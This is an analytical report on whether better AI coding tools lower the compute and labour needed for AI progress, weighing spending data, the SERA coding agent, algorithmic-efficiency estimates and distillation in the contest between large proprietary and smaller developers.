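# Whether Better AI Coding Tools Lower the Compute and Labour Needed for AI Progress

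## What AI research consumes and what the claim says

AI coding tools are programs, built on large language models, that write, test and correct code. The companies that train the leading AI models use these tools to build their next models, so a better tool may speed up work on its own successor. This possibility underlies the claim that better coding tools reduce the labour and computing power needed for each further advance in AI, and that this weakens the advantage of large proprietary developers. These developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train leading models with very large computing budgets and keep the trained parameters private. Their smaller rivals, many of them Chinese, often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

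Writing code is one of several inputs to AI research, and it is not the largest cost. How much of the claim can be true depends a good deal on the other inputs.

### From an idea to a trained model

An advance usually starts as a guess. For example, attention is the part of a language model that relates each word of a text to the others, and the compute it needs grows steeply as the text gets longer. A researcher may suspect that the model could skip most of these comparisons with little loss in performance, an idea called sparse attention. To test this, the researcher writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares them. If the result looks good, the researcher repeats the test at a larger size, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Changes that pass these tests go into the large training run that produces a model for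 release. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written from inside Anthropic, describes the two stages of such a run. In pretraining, the model learns from a large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it then learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how they do AI research. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Coming up with hypotheses mattered a great deal but seemed to take little time, while coding and debugging took a lot, even for senior people. One researcher had spent at least a month writing variants of sparse attention, and estimated that a tool able to do that sort of job would automate 60% of the work. Another thought the same tool would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The sample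 is small and the interviews predate today's tools, so they are best read as describing the job before those tools changed it.

AI research work is commonly divided between research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) assigns engineers the tasks that are mostly code: implementing experiments, finding bugs, making programs run faster, building simulated environments for models to practise in, and collecting and generating data. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results, choose between ideas and decide which ones get computing time.

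Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, modelled its list on the US Labor Department's database of occupations, which covers AI research only in very broad terms. The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which the website Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Coding fits most naturally under Build, though people write code for experiments at every stage of a model's development. Run is more mixed, and includes watching a training run and fixing it when something goes wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to customers stable. Deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe and writing the memo that explains the results to colleagues involve hardly any coding.

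Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, the AI assists but a human mostly directs the work; at 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and a human approves the result; at 5, there is little or no human involvement. Epoch admits the ratings are subjective. A count of automated tasks also wouldn't directly measure time saved, since some tasks take minutes and others weeks, and a researcher who gets the code in an hour may still wait days for the experiment.

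### Where the money goes

In this report, labour means the working time of researchers and engineers. Compute means computing power, which can be measured in operations, chip-hours or dollars. Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas and training compute to train a particular model. Companies also need compute for inference, which means running finished models for customers.

Companies seldom publish how they divide their spending. Epoch AI has pieced together a breakdown for Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The two Chinese companies had to disclose their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

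| Spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | included in "other" | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 2,900 | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Anthropic column is based on press reports of the company's own projections, which can be checked against a prospectus that leaked in September 2026. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, close to the $6.8 billion total of Epoch's two compute rows. But revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion imply operating costs of about $12.7 billion, so Epoch's figure for staff and everything else is probably too low.

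The Chinese accounts are firmer. They show that MiniMax spent about three times as much on compute for research and development (R&D) as on its entire staff, and Zhipu about two and a half times as much. If a coding tool let MiniMax do the same work with half its people, the company would save roughly 8% of its expenses. The larger benefit would be getting more research from the same people, which generally means running more experiments.

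Those experiments already take more compute than the final training runs of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of each company's R&D compute spending that went to those final runs. It was 9.6% of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% of $216 million for Zhipu in the twelve months to mid-2025, and 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax in the twelve months to September 2025. For the two Chinese companies, they took R&D compute spending from the listing documents, estimated the number of operations used to train each released model, and converted operations into dollars using assumptions about chip prices and how fully training runs use their chips.

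These estimates are very uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and without the Hailuo family, final runs' share of the company's spending drops to about 12%. Still, no plausible adjustment would make final runs most of the spending.

Besides experiments, the remainder includes generating synthetic data (training text that models write) and training models that are never released. The shares are of R&D compute, which excludes inference. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says more loosely that most compute spending goes to experiments, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and inference. Final runs also take a larger share of operations than of dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often through failed jobs, debugging and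 waiting.

### Three claims in one

To judge whether an AI advance now takes less compute and labour, we first have to define an advance. One useful measure is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a fixed level of capability. An innovation that reduces the compute needed is a compute multiplier. For example, if sparse attention halved the training compute needed, it would be a multiplier of two, and finding it would count as one advance of that size.

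The claim about coding tools then contains three statements, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- Each advance needs less labour than before.
- Each advance needs less compute than before.
- The advantage of large proprietary developers shrinks.

Better coding tools can reduce the labour needed for an advance while increasing the compute. When code takes almost no effort to write, a researcher may test ten variants of an idea instead of being limited to two, and so reach the same advance with less of their own time and more computing time. The tools can also reduce compute if they catch bugs that would spoil an expensive run or help a team choose better experiments. The section "Whether saved labour can replace computing power" covers the formula economists use for how well saved labour can make up for scarce compute.

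Even if labour and compute both became cheaper, the large developers might keep their lead. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, and Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap stays tenfold when both sides benefit equally from the same improvement. Cheaper inputs would change the gap only if one side benefited more than the other. The lead could also shrink for reasons that have little to do with coding tools, such as distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

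Finding a method and using it are separate costs, and much of the disagreement over smaller developers is about this difference. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $40 million on forty experiments. Thirty-nine fail, and one yields a method that halves the cost of a training run from $100 million to $50 million. A rival that learns how the method works can confirm it with a few tests and then train at the lower price. Coding tools might help developers find methods, copy them, or both, and a developer that mostly copies gains most from help with copying.

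Denain and Wu looked for evidence of such borrowing. A company that learns from others what works should be able to skip many experiments and put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Zhipu's is about the same as OpenAI's, and data from three companies with wide error bars are too limited to show whether borrowing has this effect. Whatever MiniMax and Zhipu have borrowed, both still use far more compute for experiments than for final runs.

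The cost of one advance also differs from a company's total spending, which has kept climbing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. These increases don't refute the claim, because if the cost of an advance halves and a company pursues five times as many, its research bill will be two and a half times as large. Much of the growth also pays for serving customers. Total spending still affects competition between developers, because a company that can afford five times as many cheaper advances may pull further ahead.

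### Why ideas get harder to find

Research tends to need more resources as it progresses. People try the obvious improvements first, so those that remain are subtler or take more background knowledge to see. Each new method also has to improve on a system that already contains all the earlier ones, and in AI it has to be shown to work at ever larger scale. The same pattern occurs outside AI. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that the industry had kept doubling the density of computer chips at a regular pace by adding researchers, and that this took more than eighteen times as many as in the early 1970s.

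If, in a made-up example, each gain of a given size takes 5% more work than the one before, the work per gain about doubles after fourteen gains. A coding tool that doubles each researcher's output would by then only return the team to its starting pace. "Less labour than before" could therefore mean that an advance takes less labour than it would have without the tool, or that it takes less than the previous advance did. The first claim is much easier to meet, and it can be true even when each advance takes more labour than the last. The second holds over time only if the tools raise researchers' output faster than the work per gain grows.

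### From line completion to agents

AI coding tools have changed a lot in a few years. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested how to finish the line or function a programmer was typing. The programmer decided what to write, read each suggestion and ran the result. Chat assistants then let programmers ask for a whole function or an explanation of an error, but programmers still had to copy code between the chat and their editor.

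A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code takes a goal in ordinary language, reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, over many steps and with little human help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the most advanced model at the time completed 80% of tasks that take an expert programmer an hour and ten minutes. Later models can complete longer tasks.

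In 2024, only two of the eight researchers in Owen's study expected agents to implement code and experiments from a plain description within five years, and one of the eight called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. By early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing that some of the strongest engineers he knew handed almost all their coding to AI. Chan and colleagues, who quote him, also note that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Such wide use does not show how much time the tools save, and trials have had mixed results.

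Agents do some research work that nobody would have done by hand. At a workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues heard from an employee of a leading AI company who was using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. Such work uses compute both to run the agents and to train on what they produce. Owen's researchers had already named the compute that agents need as a possible limit on automation, particularly for agents that run their own experiments.

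## The case that progress is getting cheaper for smaller developers

Small AI developers lack the hundreds of engineers and very large computing budgets that OpenAI and Google have. The case for cheaper progress is that both shortages matter less each year. A university lab that could never hire a large engineering team can subscribe to a coding agent. The lab may gain more from the agent than a big company does, because the agent takes on work that nobody at the lab had time for but that the company already had people doing. Better training methods also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and many of these methods appear in published papers.

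Engineering effort is a barrier to building coding agents. One common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts thousands of programming tasks and learns from its successes. This requires isolated environments where the model's code can run safely, and software that coordinates them with the training. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) report in *SERA* that recent papers of this kind had an average of twelve or more authors. Their own team of five, including two advisers, built a competitive coding agent with a simpler method.

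### A coding agent built with 32 GPUs

SERA comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. Tim Dettmers, who led the work, was known for methods that let large models run on cheaper hardware. In August 2024 he switched from that work to coding agents, and in a blog post he describes a year of publishing nothing and feeling irrelevant.

His benchmark was SWE-bench, which is built from real bug reports and change requests in twelve public Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code, and must write a patch (a set of line-by-line changes). It solves the task if the tests that failed before the patch now pass and nothing else breaks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers have checked.

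Dettmers started with a small open-weight model that solved almost nothing, largely because it kept getting function names slightly wrong. Correcting the names automatically raised its score to 7%, and further repairs raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at the time. Illness stopped his work in February 2025. For a while, the project had little more than 32 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and one intern, Ethan Shen, who was new to coding agents.

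The team first tried teaching a model to search code before teaching it to edit. The model learned to search from only 500 examples, but teaching it to edit took as much compute as teaching both skills together, so they dropped the split. Next they inserted bugs into working code and trained the model on a stronger model's repairs. Rival teams ran tests to confirm that each bug and repair was real, but Shen could not build the infrastructure for this alone, so the team only checked whether a repair partly matched the known answer. They also noticed that the stronger model, when given a vague prompt, often tidied the code instead of fixing a bug, and that these examples were useful too. They eventually stopped inserting bugs.

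The final method works like this:

1. The program picks a function from a working codebase and tells a strong "teacher" model that there is a bug related to it. It draws the type of bug from a list of 51. Usually no such bug exists.
2. The teacher explores the code and changes something, perhaps adding a missing check or correcting the documentation. The program saves the patch and the full record of the teacher's steps, called a trajectory.
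3. The teacher writes a description of the change, in the style programmers use when they submit one for review.
4. The teacher starts again from the original code with only this description, and tries to make the same change. This gives a second trajectory and a second patch.
5. The program calculates what share of the first patch's lines reappear in the second. If the first patch has ten lines and the second contains six of them, the overlap is 0.6. The team calls this soft verification, and it requires no tests.
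6. A smaller "student" model learns to imitate the trajectories.

The fifth step mattered very little. In experiments with up to 7,400 trajectories, students scored about the same whatever overlap the team required, even when it required none. Shen and colleagues suspect that the students were mainly learning to navigate a codebase and turn a request into an edit, which they can also learn from flawed examples. They warn that correct examples may become necessary once a model has mastered those skills.

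The strongest SERA model solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified when it could take in about 64,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. With half that context it scored 49.5%, about double the 24.4% of the model it started from. Ai2's *Open Coding Agents* (2026) puts the compute cost of matching the best earlier open-source result at about $400. The paper gives the comparisons behind such figures, assuming $2 for an hour on one GPU:

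| Earlier open system | Its score | Its cost | SERA's cost for that score | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 32.6% | $3,395 | $60 | 57 times |
| SkyRL-Agent | 39.4% | $9,202 | $352 | 26 times |
| DeepSWE | 42.2% | $18,360 | $1,920 | 9.6 times |

The $400 figure corresponds to the SkyRL row. DeepSWE, which is also open, had scored higher than SkyRL, and SERA's saving over it is much smaller. Part of the 57-fold saving over SWE-smith comes from using a cheaper teacher, since SWE-smith's developers paid for a proprietary Anthropic model. When Shen and colleagues gave SERA and SWE-smith the same teacher and the same number of examples, SERA still scored higher, at 30.0% to 25.3%.

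These figures also cover only the final recipe, not salaries, abandoned approaches or the paper's experiments, which compared 78 conditions with three runs each. SERA is therefore much better evidence that it has become cheap to use a known method than that it has become cheap to find one.

### What SERA owed to coding tools and to larger models

Dettmers attributes the small SERA team's productivity to careful measurement, cheap experiments and Shen's talent. Neither he nor the paper credits coding tools. Claude Code came out the day after Shen started, but it appears in the account mainly as an interface for using SERA. The team may well have written code with such tools, but there is no evidence of how much time this saved, or whether the project would have failed without them.

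Coding agents did contribute to SERA by generating training data. The teacher model worked inside SWE-agent, an open program that lets a model view files, edit them and run commands, and produced more than 200,000 trajectories, which a team of five could not have written by hand. If this counts as a coding tool replacing labour, SERA is a good example, though the replacement used compute.

The result relied heavily on larger models from other developers. The student, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3-32B, was trained on examples from two Zhipu teacher models, GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6. When Shen and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning from the examples and kept only its actions, the student's score fell from 41% to 23%. The student was learning a good deal from the teacher's reasoning, which makes SERA a case of distillation.

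Shen and colleagues say that a student's ability is largely limited by its teacher's. SERA scored 49.5%, while its teacher, GLM-4.6, scored 60.8% in the same setting. At the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists, they expect that developers may still need reinforcement learning and its infrastructure.

They think a small developer could beat a large one in one area, its own private code, which no outside company has trained on. For about $1,300, they trained student models on 8,000 trajectories from a single project. The student scored 52.2% on tasks from Django, a web framework, against 51.2% for its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. It also scored slightly higher on SymPy, a mathematics library, but clearly lower on a third project, Sphinx. The two wins are small enough to be noise, and with a longer context the teacher was ahead on all three. Still, the student came close to a teacher more than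 three times its size, so it could be useful to a company that can't send its code outside.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

SERA is only one method for one kind of task, so researchers test whether the same capability takes less compute across the field by comparing the training compute of models released at different times. A well-known 2024 estimate used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the estimate was that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3.

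Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher figure, about sixfold a year. They first used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses the same approach.) They then assumed that capability depends on compute as follows:

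C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(1.77), or about 6, each year.

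The weak point is k, which can't be estimated much more precisely than "several times a year". The first two Llama families imply gains of five and four times a year, and the third implies twenty. With statistical error, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Other estimates vary just as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal review of the evidence, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. Its author also worked on the 2024 estimate and concedes that it wrongly treated all companies' methods as equally good at any given time. One critic argues that correcting this could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower.

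Even at the low estimates, a developer who only wants to reach a fixed level of capability soon needs much less compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the least training compute used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell about fiftyfold over that period. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

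These figures are somewhat exaggerated. The fiftyfold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model, and the count excludes that larger model's training.

At the top of the range, however, Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, and the compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Some of this rests on outside guesses about how much compute companies used for their secret models, but the pattern held when they excluded those guesses. Developers now need very little compute to match the best models of the past, but far more than before to match the current best.

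Coding agents cannot have caused most of the efficiency trend, because it began before they existed. The 2024 estimate covers models up to 2023, and Claude Code appeared in 2025. An earlier study of image recognition found a similar pace, with compute needs halving every nine months. Agents can account only for a change in the trend. If compute needs would have fallen sixfold in a year without agents and fell eightfold with them, agents would have contributed a factor of about 1.3.

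Ho and colleagues found signs that frontier capability began growing nearly twice as fast around April 2024. But that is too early for agents like Claude Code to be the cause. Capability also rises when companies simply use more compute, and the detection method wrongly found a change in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

### The Meek Models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the gap between rich and poor developers closes even when both benefit equally from better methods. They reason that each further multiplication of compute yields a smaller improvement, so even an enormous advantage in compute eventually makes little difference to what a model can do.

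They measure improvement by pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text. Their formula for the loss L of a well-designed model trained with C operations is:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. With these numbers, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and 1.7.

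Two hypothetical developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every new model, while the rich one multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the rich developer's grows about 14-fold.

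With these values, the difference in loss starts at zero, rises to about 0.20 after a little more than three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, when the rich developer is spending over 300,000 times as much. It shrinks because the meek model is still improving, while the rich one is so close to the loss floor that it can barely improve.

This convergence depends on three assumptions that are open to doubt. The first is that both models learn to predict the same fixed body of text, which is why they share a floor. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether the result holds when models learn by reinforcement learning or from synthetic data, both of which leading developers now use. A model that practises programming or mathematics isn't limited to imitating human text, and it is unclear where its floor would be, or whether it has one.

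Second, loss has to be a fair measure of capability. The researchers acknowledge that only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that has learned arithmetic may have only a slightly lower loss than one that hasn't. In a contest, a small edge may also be enough to win every time.

Third, the argument assumes that a small developer gets every improvement in methods immediately and benefits from it as much as a rich one does. In practice, companies keep some methods secret. Mertens and colleagues estimated that company-specific techniques contributed about as much as shared ones to the efficiency of small models.

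The paper has little evidence on training costs, which matter most to developers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were quickly approaching the best models. That helps users, but a model that is cheap to run can still be expensive to train. Their only measure of training cost was a rough proxy, the number of parameters. By that measure the gap was steady or growing, though they call the data inconclusive.

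### Better data and methods that pay off at scale

Whether small developers share in rising efficiency depends on where the gains come from. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek's V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. But the two designs are fairly similar, and a few changes to the architecture seem unlikely to explain a gain that large.

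Epoch AI's first explanation is better data. Early models learned from raw web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite their text, and use other models to generate more of it, for the tasks they care about. Collecting good data is expensive, which puts small developers at a disadvantage. Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. But small developers can easily copy data that others publish, such as the SERA trajectories, all of which Ai2 released.

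The second explanation is that some innovations help much more at large scale. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and the researchers tried to find the innovations responsible. They trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change of architecture, reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still left the total gain under a hundredfold.

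Repeating the comparison at several model sizes showed that the newer architecture's advantage grows as models get bigger. The older architecture was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The newer one was the transformer, introduced in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

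A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data follows the same pattern. Under an influential 2020 recipe, developers with more compute mostly made their models larger. A 2022 recipe, known as Chinchilla, increased model size and training data in equal proportion. The two recipes hardly differ for small models, but the older one wastes more compute as models grow.

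Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extended these trends to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 operations, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla recipe for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the first two make up 88% of the gain. At 10^16 operations, total progress might have been only twentyfold, less than the gain from better chips over a decade. They conclude that developers with more compute have benefited more from better algorithms.

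I would put limited weight on the exact numbers.

The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend to about 100,000 times more compute. The study includes no experiments on data and stops before reasoning models. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap.

Small developers can also afford far more computation than the "small" scale in this finding. At the price Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume, 10^16 operations cost about ten cents and 10^22 cost about $100,000. A modest company can therefore afford the scale at which the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, both public, help. But the leading developers have since moved to much larger runs, and small developers cannot benefit from any newer method that helps only at that scale.

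Unequal gains would also weaken the Meek Models argument. In a pessimistic case, the meek developer's methods improve only twentyfold per decade, the rate at the ten-cent scale, while the rich developer's still improve 2.8-fold a year. Under the same formula, the difference in loss then peaks at about 0.41 instead of 0.20, and is still about 0.30 after ten years instead of 0.09.

Scale also affects who discovers new methods. A method that works well only in large runs may look useless in a small test, so a developer with 32 GPUs could try it and discard it. Coding agents don't remove this obstacle, because they make the test easier to write but don't give the developer the compute to run a larger one. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that progress may have favoured large scale because compute was growing, and that researchers with a fixed supply might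 develop methods suited to small runs. This fits SERA, whose team dropped tests and reinforcement learning largely because it couldn't afford them.

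## The case that large developers gain most from better tools

There are two main arguments for doubting that better coding tools help small developers catch up. One is that computing power determines which companies lead, so saving labour changes little. The other is that coding agents speed up research a great deal, and most of all at the companies that own the best models and the most chips. Large developers keep their lead in both arguments, but labour matters more in the second.

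### Who benefits more

Epoch AI makes the compute argument in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay about "compute-poor" developers, which have roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. Equal efficiency gains would leave that gap unchanged, so the essay's test for any gain is whether it helps these developers much more than compute-rich ones. A method that cut the compute needed fivefold for compute-poor developers alone would shrink their tenfold disadvantage to twofold.

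The Chinese company DeepSeek is the main reason to think a small developer might manage this. Its R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, may have taken ten times as many, though that figure is a guess. R1 still came close to OpenAI's models on some benchmarks.

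Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with little compute could catch up with the leaders: inventing better methods faster than they do, copying their methods, or training on the outputs of their models. Only inventing better methods could put the developer ahead, though catching up would make it easier to overtake the leaders later.

### Inventing and copying methods

DeepSeek has invented important methods, including MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for attention, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Scarcity may encourage this kind of work, because a developer short of compute has good reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a company with a far larger training run loses more when a risky idea fails.

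Epoch AI still expects developers with more compute to innovate faster, because they can run more experiments and pay for better researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is about twofold even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI also produced most of the big innovations, including modern transformer language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with compute). Epoch AI concedes that those discoveries may not have needed much compute, which makes them weaker evidence that compute speeds up innovation.

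Copying has worked surprisingly well. Epoch AI's best-documented case is RoseTTAFold, a rival to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design. It scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute.

Reasoning models spread even faster. Several developers released their own within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI has also heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Anthropic has a lot of compute, so the rumour, if true, mainly shows how quickly the leading developers copy each other.

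The leaders can copy smaller developers too, especially those that publish their models. Researchers also move in both directions, some from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI and others from universities to large companies. Copying takes time. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while its rivals kept working.

Economists have measured a similar effect in other industries. By one estimate, a firm's market value rises 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI admits that market value is a poor stand-in for research progress, but an effect of that size seems unlikely to cancel a tenfold gap in compute.

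### How much distillation saves

Distillation passes the test better than invention or copying, because a developer that already has the best model has no stronger teacher to learn from. The most detailed evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. In the table, AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

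| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student nearly matches its teacher on MATH but loses almost a third of the teacher's score on GPQA. The smallest student's 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. A developer that looked only at MATH would therefore greatly overestimate the reduction.

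There is less evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this suggests about a sixfold reduction in compute, excluding the compute used for the teacher. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

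Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, particularly those requiring a lot of factual knowledge.

Developers can also get enough training data. The R1 examples came to about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and says that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At around 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the R1 examples.

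Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability several-fold, but less than tenfold. Developers would probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning for models that reason well across many kinds of task, and the leaders could stop selling access to their best models. Epoch AI concludes that compute-poor developers probably can't fully make up for a tenfold compute gap. It calls its evidence limited and says another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this conclusion. The compute gap could also change, for example if Chinese companies rent more chips abroad or China makes more of its own.

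Even a partial saving from distillation could matter a lot. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and a small developer gets those improvements as soon as everyone else. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would reach the leader's current level in about fifteen months. If distillation cut the compute it needed by another factor of five, it would get there in less than five months. It would still be behind, but many customers might not care about a gap that small.

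### The same test for coding tools

Coding tools that everyone can buy help most where a labour shortage limits research. Suppose a large company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week and enough staff to prepare 50, while a small lab has enough chips to run 10 and enough staff to prepare 5. A tool that doubles everyone's coding speed lets the company run 100 experiments a week and the lab 10, so the company still runs ten times as many.

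Now suppose the lab's staff can prepare only 2 experiments a week, and the tool makes coding five times faster. The lab goes from 2 experiments to 10, while the company goes from 50 to 100, the most its chips can run. The gap falls from 25-fold to tenfold. The remaining gap comes from compute, so better tools can shrink it further only if they also reduce the compute each experiment needs or help the lab choose better experiments.

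The five-person SERA team resembles the second lab, but large companies may be short of labour too. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* cites pay packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars as a sign that talent limits the leading developers. Those offers probably pay for judgement about which experiments to run more than for coding speed, so they don't show how much a coding tool would help.

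A shortage of chips matters less when a small developer uses the tools to copy existing work, because copying takes few experiments and more of the job is writing code.

### Stronger models in private

The examples so far assume that both sides use the same tools, but a company that builds a new model can use it before anyone else. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, called GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in the period before its general release. In a post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he wrote that productivity rose so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by about six months. Sottiaux has an interest in promoting the product and gave no measurements, but a change to the company's schedule is at least a concrete result.

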